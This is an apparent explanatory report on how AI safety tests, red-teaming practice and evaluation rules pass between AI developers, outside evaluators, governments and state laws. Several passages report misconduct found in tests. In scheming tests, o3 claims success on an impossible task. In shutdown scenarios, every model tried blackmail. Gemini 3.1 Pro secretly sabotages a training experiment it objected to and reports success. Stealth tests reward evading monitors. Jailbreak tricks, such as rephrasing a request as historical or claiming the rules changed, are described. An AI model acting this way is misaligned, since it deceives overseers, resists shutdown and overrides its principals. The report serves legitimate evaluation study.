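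In cybersecurity, the most widely shared test is Cybench, which researchers at Stanford built from 40 problems set in hacking competitions. The model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable program, or decode a message, to find a hidden string of text called a flag. A computer can check the flag automatically, so other laboratories can run the test without expert graders. Anthropic uses 35 of the problems, and Meta and xAI also report results.

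CyberGym is closer to the work of a real attacker. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, made its 1,507 tasks from past vulnerabilities in open-source software. The model receives the faulty code and a description of the flaw, and must write an input that triggers it. It succeeds if the input crashes the faulty program but not the repaired one. Anthropic treats CyberGym as a test of cyber risk. The Chinese developer Z.ai published GLM-5's score of 43.2% in a technical report, but the evidence shows Z.ai using the test only to measure performance.

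### AI research and deception

MLE-Bench is the clearest case in the table of one developer using a rival's test. OpenAI built it from 75 past competitions on Kaggle, a website where data scientists compete to train the most accurate model for a problem. An AI agent trains a model and submits its predictions. The scoring software then compares them with the human entries to determine whether they would have won a medal. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI used 30 of the competitions and counted a bronze medal or better as a success. Meta ran the benchmark on Muse Spark to judge whether the model could speed up AI development beyond Meta's ability to evaluate it. Meta left the competitions out of the training data and cut off internet access so that the model could not look up winning solutions.

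RE-Bench, which METR made, also measures ability in AI research, but Google DeepMind is the only developer in the index known to use it.

The companies share least when they test for deception. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI made the MASK benchmark to distinguish lying from being wrong. The tester first asks a model neutral questions to find out what it treats as true, then puts it under pressure to say something else. The model counts as dishonest if what it says under pressure contradicts its earlier answers, whether or not those were correct. xAI's safety framework includes a limit on the MASK score, but none of the other eight developers reports the test by name in the index.

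Google DeepMind tests whether a model could carry out a deception, because its researchers reason that a model without stealth and an understanding of its own situation could not do severe harm by scheming. In 2025, they introduced five challenges that test stealth and eleven that test situational awareness. In one stealth challenge, the model handles customer-support tickets under rules that slow it down, while a separate system makes occasional checks. The model can score highest by working out when it can break the rules without penalty. In one situational awareness challenge, the model has to notice that its settings limit its output to less than the task requires, and then change them.

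Google DeepMind reported results for four of the stealth challenges and all eleven awareness challenges. Gemini 3 Pro solved one of the four and three of the eleven. When the researchers introduced the challenges, they also tried them on OpenAI's models, so a rival could have used them without difficulty, but the index lists no rival that did.

MASK and the Google DeepMind challenges can't replace each other, because a model may lie readily but badly, or be able to deceive but have no tendency to. Anthropic has its own tests for covert abilities, including SHADE-Arena. The main thing rivals share in this area may be an outside evaluator, Apollo Research, which has tested models for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

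### How a test reaches a rival

Most of these benchmarks spread because their makers published the questions and the scoring code. Rival developers can download WMDP or Cybench without contacting each other. But once questions are on the internet, they can end up in a model's training data, and the model may then recall answers instead of working them out. FutureHouse kept about a fifth of LAB-Bench private for this reason. A model that does much better on the public questions than on the private ones was probably trained on the public ones.

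SecureBio protects its virology questions more strictly. It does not publish the test, so developers need its cooperation to use it. SecureBio also tests some models itself, including GPT-5.5. This means it can use the same prompts and settings for every company, and the answers are less likely to leak, but the developer must give an outsider access to its model, often before release.

A benchmark also needs software to present each task, run the model's commands and record the score. The UK AI Security Institute released Inspect, free software for this, in May 2024. A test in Inspect consists mainly of a dataset of tasks, a "solver" that controls how the model attempts them, and a "scorer" that grades the results. A tester can switch from one company's model to another's without changing any of these. The institute also helps run a public collection of tests written for Inspect, which includes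 LAB-Bench, WMDP, Cybench and MLE-Bench. A company that uses this collection gets the institute's way of running each test as well as the questions.

Inspect's spread is harder to trace than a benchmark's, because a developer can report its score on Cybench without naming the software it used. Descriptions of the test set-up don't show whether a developer used Inspect either. Meta ran its cyber tests with a simple ReAct agent, in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. Inspect provides such an agent, and the British institute has used one in its own tests. But ReAct was published before Inspect, so Meta's use of it doesn't show that Meta took anything from the institute.

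Developers may also reuse a benchmark's scaffold, the program around a model that lets it use tools and divide a task into steps. Scaffolds can change results considerably. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best scaffolds raised average success on a software-engineering benchmark by almost 40% in late 2024, compared with the best model in a minimal set-up. A company that borrows a benchmark's scaffold along with its tasks removes one reason for its scores to differ from a rival's.

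Sometimes evaluators share only a method of analysis. The institute took METR's idea of a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, and applied it to its own cyber tasks. It found that this length was doubling roughly every eight months. METR's method was public, so the institute could use it without METR's tasks and without disclosing its own.

### RE-Bench, from METR to a threshold decision

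Wijk and colleagues at METR published RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning research tasks that each take a skilled person several hours, in November 2024. In Optimise LLM Foundry, the model has to make a fine-tuning script run faster without changing its result. In the Scaling Law Experiment, it uses small training runs to predict the best settings for a much larger one. METR gave the tasks to 61 human experts for comparison. On each task, the starting code scores 0 and a solution written by a human scores 1, so a score above 1 means the model beat that solution.

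Google DeepMind adopted RE-Bench for two of its Critical Capability Levels. A model reaches the automation level if it can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at about the same cost. It reaches the acceleration level once its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. Google DeepMind reasons that RE-Bench covers only a narrow part of researchers' work, so a model that does poorly on it is unlikely to speed up progress much. This reasoning applies only to low scores, because a model could do well on the benchmark's seven narrow tasks and still be unable to replace a research team.

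The company also took over most of METR's procedure. It used METR's "Modular" scaffold with minimal changes and gave the model a total of 32 hours per task, divided into 16 attempts of two hours. It then estimated how much the result depended on luck:

1. It ran the model 24 times on each task.
2. It drew many random samples of 16 runs from those 24.
3. It took the best score in each sample, as if the model had made 16 attempts and submitted the best one.
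4. It used the spread of those best scores to calculate a 95% confidence interval.

If a sample can include the same run more than once, as is usual with this method, the best of the 24 runs appears in about half of the samples (1 − (23/24)^16 = 49%). One lucky run far ahead of the others would therefore produce a wide interval. For the Scaling Law Experiment, Google DeepMind used the average instead, because the model cannot see its score on that task and so could not choose its best attempt.

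Google DeepMind left out two of the seven tasks because they need internet access, and it took the human results in its comparison from METR's paper. By the standards of evidence set out earlier, this is documented borrowing in procedure, because Google DeepMind cites the source, names the scaffold and reproduces arbitrary details such as the 32-hour budget. It added the alert threshold, a lower mark that warns the company a model might reach a Critical Capability Level before the next assessment.

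Google DeepMind has used RE-Bench in safety decisions about several models. According to the AI Agent Index, a database hosted by MIT, the company used the benchmark when it decided that Gemini 2.5 Pro was below the threshold. In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro scored about twice as high as the 2.5 models on two tasks, Optimise LLM Foundry and Scaling Law Experiment, and about the same on the others. Its overall score was still substantially below the alert threshold. The company found that the model had reached none of its Critical Capability Levels and judged it acceptable to release.

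Three months later, the result was closer to one that might worry a company. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), the average rose to 1.27, from 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. On Optimise LLM Foundry, the model cut the script's running time from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the human solution. The company reported that the average was still below the alert threshold, but the card doesn't give the threshold as a number, so readers can't tell how close 1.27 came to it. A review of the release, *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, complained about the lack of detail in the safety results.

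Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) included a "holistic assessment" of the risks from automated AI research. It found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, but some automation of individual components with humans still involved. These findings concern AI's effects on real research, which RE-Bench can only be used to predict.

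### Tests that stay private

The companies' most revealing tests are often those that rivals cannot copy. OpenAI tests research ability with 41 real bugs from its own experiments and 20 technical problems that each delayed its work by at least a day. Those problems are realistic because they come from confidential projects, which would also make them hard for OpenAI to share. Anthropic also has an internal suite of AI research tasks, and it developed a test in which a model tries to turn Firefox browser crashes into working attacks.

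Google DeepMind has published the idea behind its cyber tests but kept the tasks private. Its researchers described how they divide an attack into stages and look for the skills that most limit attackers. An unnamed outside company then helped Google DeepMind build private challenges from this analysis. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hardest problems in the original set, which put it above the alert threshold for cyberattack. It solved none of 13 newer challenges that simulate a complete attack, which helped persuade Google DeepMind that the model was still below the Critical Capability Level. A rival could use the published analysis to build similar challenges, but the two companies could not compare scores.

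Governments also keep tests private. The UK AI Security Institute has two unpublished sets of more than 280 questions each, one for biology and one for chemistry. People with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38% on the biology set and 48% on the chemistry set. The institute withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. It can compare rival developers' models on the same private questions, but its public report combines results from many models and doesn't rank developers, so the public sees only the overall trend.

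## How does red-teaming practice pass between companies and governments?

Red-teaming spreads mainly through people who change jobs or take on new clients, and through the contracts that give them access to models. A developer can send a rival a benchmark as a file, but red-teaming depends on a person's skill in reading each answer, guessing where the model is weak and deciding what to try next. Someone with expert knowledge also has to judge whether an alarming answer would help an attacker. The work often requires a version of the model without its usual safeguards, which only the developer can supply.

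Developers can turn part of red-teaming into a benchmark. OpenAI (2025) describes a test in which a user tries, over several messages, to make a model break the instructions it received at the start. Human red-teamers found messages that worked on particular OpenAI models, and OpenAI then replayed them word for word to other models. This takes little effort, and any company that had the messages could do it. But a script cannot adapt when a new model answers differently, so a model may pass only because its weaknesses differ from those the red-teamers found.

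### The evaluators that rivals share

Outside evaluators that work for several developers are the most direct channel between rivals. The table draws mainly on evidence that the Future of Life Institute collected in late 2025. The last column lists what each evaluator could reuse with its next client, but it doesn't prove that any evaluator has done so.

| Evaluator | Developers it has worked with | What it tests | What it could reuse |
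|---|---|---|---|
| METR | OpenAI, Anthropic | Automated AI research, self-copying, sabotage | Research tasks, time horizons, experience of reviewing risk reports |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta | Deception, scheming, awareness of being tested | Simulated jobs that tempt a model to deceive |
| SecureBio | OpenAI, Anthropic | Help with biological weapons | Unpublished virology questions, expert red-teaming |
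| Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs) | OpenAI, Anthropic | Evading detection, attacking networks, exploiting software flaws | Simulated attacks |
| UK AI Security Institute | OpenAI, Anthropic | Cyberattack, biology, chemistry, safeguards, misaligned behaviour | Private question sets, Inspect, methods of breaking safeguards |
| CAISI | OpenAI, Anthropic | Cyberattack, biology, chemistry, safeguards | Its own tests and draft guidance |

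In late 2024, the two government institutes also jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1, both before release. Each institute could see how the other worked, and both could apply what they learned from testing one company's model to testing the other company's.

Developers differ in how much access they give evaluators. The longest continuous access OpenAI gave any evaluator before releasing GPT-5 was two to three weeks, and the deepest was to a "helpful-only" model, one not trained to refuse harmful requests. Google DeepMind allowed three to five weeks for Gemini 2.5 Pro and switched off the safety filters around the model, but did not provide a helpful-only version. xAI provided one for Grok 4 and allowed more than five weeks. Anthropic gave the British institute an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September 2025, a week before release.

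These differences in access limit how well a method transfers. A tester with a helpful-only model can measure the model's knowledge fairly directly. If the developer has only switched off the filters, the tester must first get past the refusals trained into the model.

Evaluators may publish their own tests of OpenAI's released models without its approval. Work they did before release falls under a confidentiality agreement, so OpenAI reviews it before publication. METR was still able to publish its full report on GPT-5. OpenAI has the final say over which of an evaluator's findings appear in its system card. In late 2025, Anthropic also reviewed evaluators' reports before publication and could redact them.

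The outside evaluators of Gemini 2.5 Pro gave Google DeepMind their analyses, raw data and test materials, and the company's staff rated the severity of the findings and wrote the reports. Google DeepMind could learn a good deal about the evaluators' methods from this material, but outsiders couldn't tell whose methods they were because the company did not name the evaluators.

Test materials are easier to trace than judgement. A system card may credit SecureBio for a set of questions, but no one cites a habit that a red-teamer picked up while working for a previous client. The table therefore probably understates how much these evaluators carry between companies.

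Outside evaluators may soon have much more knowledge to pass on. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company had started to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. METR will publish its risk assessments, although Anthropic can require it to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic wants evaluators to understand its systems almost as well as it does. People with that access could also learn how the company elicits its models' abilities and investigates odd results, little of which appears in a system card.

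Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and with the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI arm, Faculty, was Anthropic's first embedded evaluator. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays Accenture for this work but thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Google DeepMind also pays its outside evaluators. A firm that depends on fees from a few developers has a reason not to offend them. It also has a reason to sell them all the same service, which would quickly spread its methods and any mistakes in them. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) reported doubts about the field's independence and the state of its science.

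### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's models without an intermediary, and they published the results on 27 August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All six models were already available to the public. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards outside the models that would otherwise have blocked the test questions.

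OpenAI divided its tests into four groups:

- **Following instructions in the right order.** In one test, the model had to keep a password secret while a user tried to extract it. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored perfectly. The Claude models also did slightly better than o3 on the replayed conversations, but the red-teamers had aimed those at OpenAI's models.
- **Jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards.** OpenAI put 60 forbidden questions to each model in roughly 20 disguises. All the reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, were fairly resistant. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were easier to fool.
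- **Made-up facts.** Without internet access, the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions in some tests. OpenAI's models answered far more often and made more mistakes.
- **Scheming.** OpenAI ran each of 13 simulated tasks 100 times per model and counted how often the model schemed. Sonnet 4 and o3 had the lowest rates overall. Opus 4 did worse with its reasoning switched on than with it off.

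In the tests for made-up facts, the two Claude models made fewer mistakes than o3 on one set of short factual questions because they answered fewer of them. All three models had roughly the same ratio of correct to incorrect answers.

The scheming tests, which OpenAI designed with Apollo Research, show how an evaluator's expertise can reach one company through another. In one test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that the tool would produce a much better result. Another assigns an impossible programming job to see whether the model will pretend to have finished it. When o3 was asked to write a program to sort a million numbers in under a millisecond, it recognised the requirement was unrealistic but claimed success anyway. OpenAI and Apollo had developed nearly all the tasks against OpenAI's smaller reasoning models, yet scheming rates hardly differed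 between the two companies' models.

Anthropic relied more on automated red-teaming. According to an unofficial summary of its report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, agents based on Claude generated thousands of simulated conversations with the models. Another agent investigated each model 50 times, in open-ended sessions of about 100 turns. Anthropic's researchers also built scenarios by hand, including some in which a model could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Every model attempted blackmail in at least some of them.

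The most worrying result for OpenAI was that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing than o3 or the Claude models to help simulated users with drug synthesis, biological weapons and terrorist attacks. Often a direct request was enough. Anthropic found o3 better aligned than its own Opus 4 on most measures. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that all the models except o3 showed some sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user.

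OpenAI wrote that Anthropic's findings generally matched problems it was already working on, and neither company's results prove that the other had missed a fault. OpenAI mostly gained new kinds of test, such as those for whistleblowing and bizarre behaviour, which went beyond the areas it normally prioritised. OpenAI's tests gave Anthropic more specific leads. The Claude models were most vulnerable to a trick that rephrases a harmful request as a question about the past, and o3 resisted it better.

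The two companies' models also failed in different ways. In one test, each model played a maths tutor who had to guide the student without giving the answer. Sonnet 4 resisted appeals to authority and sympathy, such as a student's plea about an urgent deadline, but tended to give in when a user claimed that the rules had changed. o3 was more vulnerable to the appeals that Sonnet 4 resisted. A red-teamer who had worked only with o3 might not have thought to claim that the rules had changed.

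OpenAI also learned that its automatic grader was unreliable. In one test, a user posing as a landlord asked for language to hide discrimination against tenants. The grader failed Opus 4 for replying with lawful criteria for choosing tenants, but passed Sonnet 4's blunt refusal. Such errors affected every model but were more common for the Claude models. After reading many of the answers, OpenAI's researchers concluded that grading errors explained most of the gap between Claude and their own reasoning models on jailbreaks. They might have missed the problem if they had tested only models that refuse the way OpenAI's usually do.

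The exercise had other limits, and both companies acknowledged some of them. OpenAI warned against sweeping conclusions because each company knew its own models better than its rival's. OpenAI's models can take instructions in a separate developer message, but Claude can't, so OpenAI left that protection out of the comparison. With the message included, o3 scored above 0.98 on the tutoring test. Anthropic used Claude to summarise and score many of the results, which may have introduced bias, and ran most of its tests in a format that may have disadvantaged OpenAI's reasoning models.

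By the standards set out earlier, the exchange was not adoption in decision, because all the models were already on sale. It was not clearly adoption in procedure either. OpenAI and Anthropic each saw the other's methods at work but ran their own tests.

Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI wanted to continue their joint tests. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic hoped that such tests would become a "regular practice", iAfrica reported, and the companies hoped that Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta would take similar approaches. But Anthropic soon withdrew OpenAI's special access in a dispute over terms of use, according to Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*.

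The companies later came close to another agreement, as The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported in September 2026. Ehsan (2026) writes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that they got as far as drafting contracts before abandoning the deal for unknown reasons. Ehsan was relaying a podcast's summary of other reporting, so these details are second-hand. By then, Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, had called the idea "the smartest safety idea in months", and Elon Musk had proposed something similar.

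Developers can test a rival's public models without its agreement, and this has become more common. Anthropic has released Petri, free software in which one AI agent creates situations for another model and keeps the conversation going. Petri makes red-teaming somewhat easier to pass on, because the agent can respond to what the model does instead of following a script.

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) used Petri to test models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Two of the five authors worked at Anthropic and another at the UK AI Security Institute. In one scenario, a model helps run a training experiment it has objected to. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid the interference in 11 of them. In the run described most fully, it replaced the experiment's key data with zeros and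 reported success. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly in one of 20 runs, and ten other models never did so in 200 runs combined.

These numbers are not a reliable ranking of the companies, because Lynch and colleagues had developed the scenario mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 and may have missed a version that would have produced the same behavior in another model. An exchange between companies can give testers access to a rival's models without their usual safeguards, which free software can't.

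### Joint tests by government institutes

Governments have kept up a more regular exchange. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It ran three joint tests in its first nine months, mainly to find out whether institutes in different countries could test a model in the same way.

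In the first round, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, made-up answers and performance in several languages. They found that small differences in method could change the results.

The second round, in February 2025, concerned safety rules in different languages. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources reports in *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) that Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the round, and that Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea also took part. The participants used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. Both human annotators and a language model graded the answers.

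The models' safeguards held up better in some languages than in others, probably because developers do most of their safety training in a few major languages. The automatic grader's agreement with people also varied by language, so a country that translated the questions and trusted the grader could mistake a grading problem for a difference in safety. Telling the two apart required people who could read the answers, which meant that sharing software was not enough to pass on this part of the method.

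In July 2025, the third round turned to agents, which plan and carry out tasks with tools. The same nine members took part, according to the UK AI Security Institute. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes tests on leaks of sensitive information and fraud, led by Singapore, and on cybersecurity, led by the United Kingdom. The participants were more interested in problems with the testing than in comparing the models. An agent's result can depend on its tools, its instructions and how long it may work, so two countries' versions of a test can differ in more ways.

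The United States does not appear in the published participant lists for the second and third rounds, although it had helped lead the first. It remained a member of the network, and CAISI hosted the group in San Diego in December 2025. That month the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025) says the change was meant to signal the priority the network gives to the science of measurement. The network dropped "safety" from its name, as the British and American institutes had already done. The United Kingdom became the network's coordinator.

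In February 2026, the network set out eight areas of agreement in the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The network agreed that evaluators should decide in advance what a test is for, report their methods so that others can repeat the work, and match elicitation to the purpose of the test. Evaluators should also check for errors, for example by reading transcripts, describe each evaluation separately, make the main findings clear to non-specialists, state their uncertainty, and consider different languages and cultures. Most of this applies to any careful experiment, which may be why ten governments could agree on it. They did not agree on what evaluators should share and what they should keep secret.

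The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first detailed guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in July 2026, around the time of a meeting in Seoul. The guidance covers only tests that software can grade, and leaves out red-teaming, uplift studies, tests of agents and tests of a model's tendencies. So far, governments have agreed most fully on automated tests, which were already the easiest kind to copy. The network hopes to cover some of the other methods later, and its members plan to pay particular attention to agents next.

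Within that scope, the guidance deals with the problem that the first round exposed. Evaluators should always grade answers the same way, but they don't always need to use the same method to obtain them. Identical prompts are best for comparing how two models respond to those prompts, but they may be unfair when the aim is to find out the most each model can do, because a prompt that suits one model may work badly with another.

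The network's guidance is also a clear, documented case of borrowing between governments. It builds on NIST AI 800-2, an American draft on automated benchmarks, and takes three of its design principles from that draft: comparability, realism and cost control. It uses the term "capability elicitation" for what the American draft calls "performance optimisation", which fits Rogers's account of adopters keeping a practice but changing its name. The guidance also recommends Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot as sources of ready-made benchmarks, so it draws on work from several members.

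The American government had wanted this kind of influence. NIST (2026) wrote in February that the network's preliminary consensus reflected many of CAISI's efforts, and that CAISI would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. NIST has an interest in claiming this influence, but the July guidance repeatedly cites the American draft, which supports the claim.

### What rivals share and what they withhold

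Companies have reasons to share red-teaming results even with competitors. A serious accident at one company could damage trust in all of them, and a rival's testers may try something the developer's own staff would not. In September 2026, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, compared the situation to the airline industry, where companies help one another on safety. He had been in talks with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies had also discussed creating a standards body.

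The strongest reason for secrecy is that a good red-teaming result can also show attackers what to do. In a paper for the network, the Canadian AI Safety Institute recommended sharing as much as possible about an evaluation's purpose and methods, except for test questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards, cyber datasets, and insights into jailbreaks, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Publication could help criminals and let the questions leak into training data. But a jailbreak that works on one company's model may also work on its rivals' models, so those rivals need to know about it. Sharing it with them confidentially would serve them better than publishing it or withholding it.

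Trade secrets are harder to separate from safety. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, partly because details of its computing power and training are commercially sensitive. Embedded evaluators may see such details, so Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). Both companies had promised outside reviewers full freedom only weeks earlier.

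The companies also fear that evaluators could take secrets to a rival. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that they have discussed having staff watch the evaluators and banning anyone from working at two laboratories at once. A ban would protect trade secrets, but it would also block the main way red-teaming skill spreads. An evaluator who discovered at one company that a common test was misleading could not then check whether another company had made the same mistake.

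Both companies dispute parts of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before decide their own methods, findings and publications. It keeps a right to approve reports by new firms while they learn how its models work. OpenAI denied seeking sign-off on entire reports. It said it normally removes confidential material and lets reviewers disclose any substantial cuts. Such disclosure is useful because readers can then tell whether a report that shows no problems has been censored.

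A developer that keeps the questions an evaluator puts to its model could train its next model on them and make the test worthless. Several developers therefore promise not to log or retain evaluators' inputs and outputs. Testing between rivals also puts the tested company at risk, because the tester could question its model at length and use the answers to train a cheaper imitation, a practice called distillation. Ehsan considers this risk an obstacle to cross-testing.

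Ehsan also points to legal liability. If a rival documents a danger and the developer releases the model anyway, a court may later see written proof that the developer knew of the danger. Musk said that the liability in that case "would be enormous". Lawyers therefore have good reason to dislike cross-testing, but the same record would push a company to fix the fault, which is a good reason for the public to want it. A company can avoid the record by refusing to take part, so Ehsan argues that cross-testing is unlikely to last unless regulators require it of everyone.

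Competition law is a less certain obstacle. It restricts agreements between competitors, and a joint decision to delay a product could look like collusion even if the motive was safety. Lehane said that OpenAI saw no need for a waiver to work with Anthropic and Google on safety. Two American senators, Jim Banks and Adam Schiff, have nevertheless proposed a narrow exemption that would let companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to steal their data. Telling a rival about a jailbreak is probably much safer legally than agreeing on a release date, but without an exemption a cautious lawyer might advise against both. Ehsan raises the opposite worry, that two dominant companies could certify each other in a way that keeps smaller rivals out without making anyone safer.

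National security limits what governments share, even with allies. A method that makes a model produce a working cyberattack is valuable to any intelligence service. China, which has some of the most capable developers, is not a member of the network. None of the three joint tests focused on biological or chemical weapons, although the British and American institutes both test models for these dangers. Secrecy could explain the gap, but the members may simply have chosen subjects that all of them had the staff to test.

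## How do laws and standards carry company methods across borders?

A law can require a developer to adopt safety practices that it could otherwise ignore in a rival's framework. In 2025, legislators and regulators in Europe and the United States began to write companies' own practices into rules, which also apply to firms that had never adopted those practices voluntarily.

### From company policy to statute

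In *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, the California Legislature took its main idea from AI companies and acknowledged doing so. It found that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as an industry best practice, but that some reported too little to protect the public. It therefore required large developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

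In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter predecessor to SB 53, and asked a group of experts for advice. An analysis by the California State Assembly (2025) describes SB 53 as a much narrower, "very light-touch" attempt to carry out the experts' recommendations. Newsom called the new law a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

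New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, closely follows California's. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains that critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that these replaced much of the text with California's language and removed the ban.

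The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), clearly copies parts of California's law. It repeats California's finding about voluntary frameworks almost word for word and lists wildfire forecasting among the benefits of AI, a more natural example in California than in New York. But New York's drafters made some changes. California asks a company to describe how it "approaches" each topic in its framework, while New York asks it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one.

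The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) uses California's approaches but New York's deadline for reporting a serious incident, which is 72 hours rather than California's 15 days. It also repeats New York's wording about when the 72 hours begin. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the three states now share the "same core regulatory template".

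Illinois also became the first state to require a yearly independent audit, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that, after hearing concerns from Anthropic and others, legislators clarified the auditors' qualifications, the contents of the audit and the protection of company secrets.

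### Who has to comply, and when

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and a separate code of practice sets out one way to meet them. Independent experts drafted the code in a process with nearly 1,000 participants, according to *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025). Only the code's Safety and Security chapter concerns dangerous capabilities.

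In early December 2026, the rules stood as follows:

- **The EU code** is voluntary, but the duties behind it have applied since 2 August 2025. Under the timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission gained the power to demand information, inspect models and order recalls on 2 August 2026. For models already on the market when the duties began, enforcement starts a year later.
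- **California's SB 53** has been in force since 1 January 2026. The framework requirement binds companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.
- **New York's RAISE Act** takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It has the same two thresholds and covers models developed, deployed or operating in the state.
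- **Illinois's SB 315**, signed in July 2026, also takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has the same thresholds. Frameworks and audits become compulsory a year later.

None of the state laws depends on whether a company signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul. New York's law could also cover a foreign developer if its model were large enough and operated in the state. But the federal government may challenge the state laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a December 2025 executive order in which President Trump told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that he considered too burdensome.

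The European Union's AI Act, as passed in 2024, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories, and says that xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. If they sell a model with systemic risk in Europe, they still have to show that they comply with the Act, but they can choose how.

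### What the rules took from the template

The table compares the company template with the EU code's safety chapter and the three state laws. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

| Step in the company template | EU code | State laws |
|---|---|---|
| Name the dangers | CBRN weapons, cyberattack, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and others the company identifies | CBRN weapons, cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, loss of control |
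| Set thresholds | The company defines its own tiers, with at least one above its models' current abilities | The company describes its own thresholds |
| Test the model | State-of-the-art elicitation, usually with independent evaluators | The company describes how it assesses models and uses outside evaluators |
| Add safeguards | The company matches safeguards and security to the risk | The company describes its safeguards and security |
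| Decide when to stop | The company proceeds only if it judges the risk acceptable | The company describes how it reviews the results before deployment |
| Assign responsibility | Oversight by senior management | The company describes its internal governance |

The state laws require companies to address the topics in the template's headings but let them decide nearly all the content. A developer that honestly described a weak test might well comply. The laws also impose no general duty to stop, and several companies had already omitted one from their own frameworks. Companies often list automated AI research as a danger, but the laws do not.

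State laws make a company's promises enforceable. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, including when a company breaks its own framework. For a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, the first penalty would be at most 0.2% of annual revenue. The Illinois audit checks whether a company has followed the law and its own framework, so a developer could pass it with a dangerous model.

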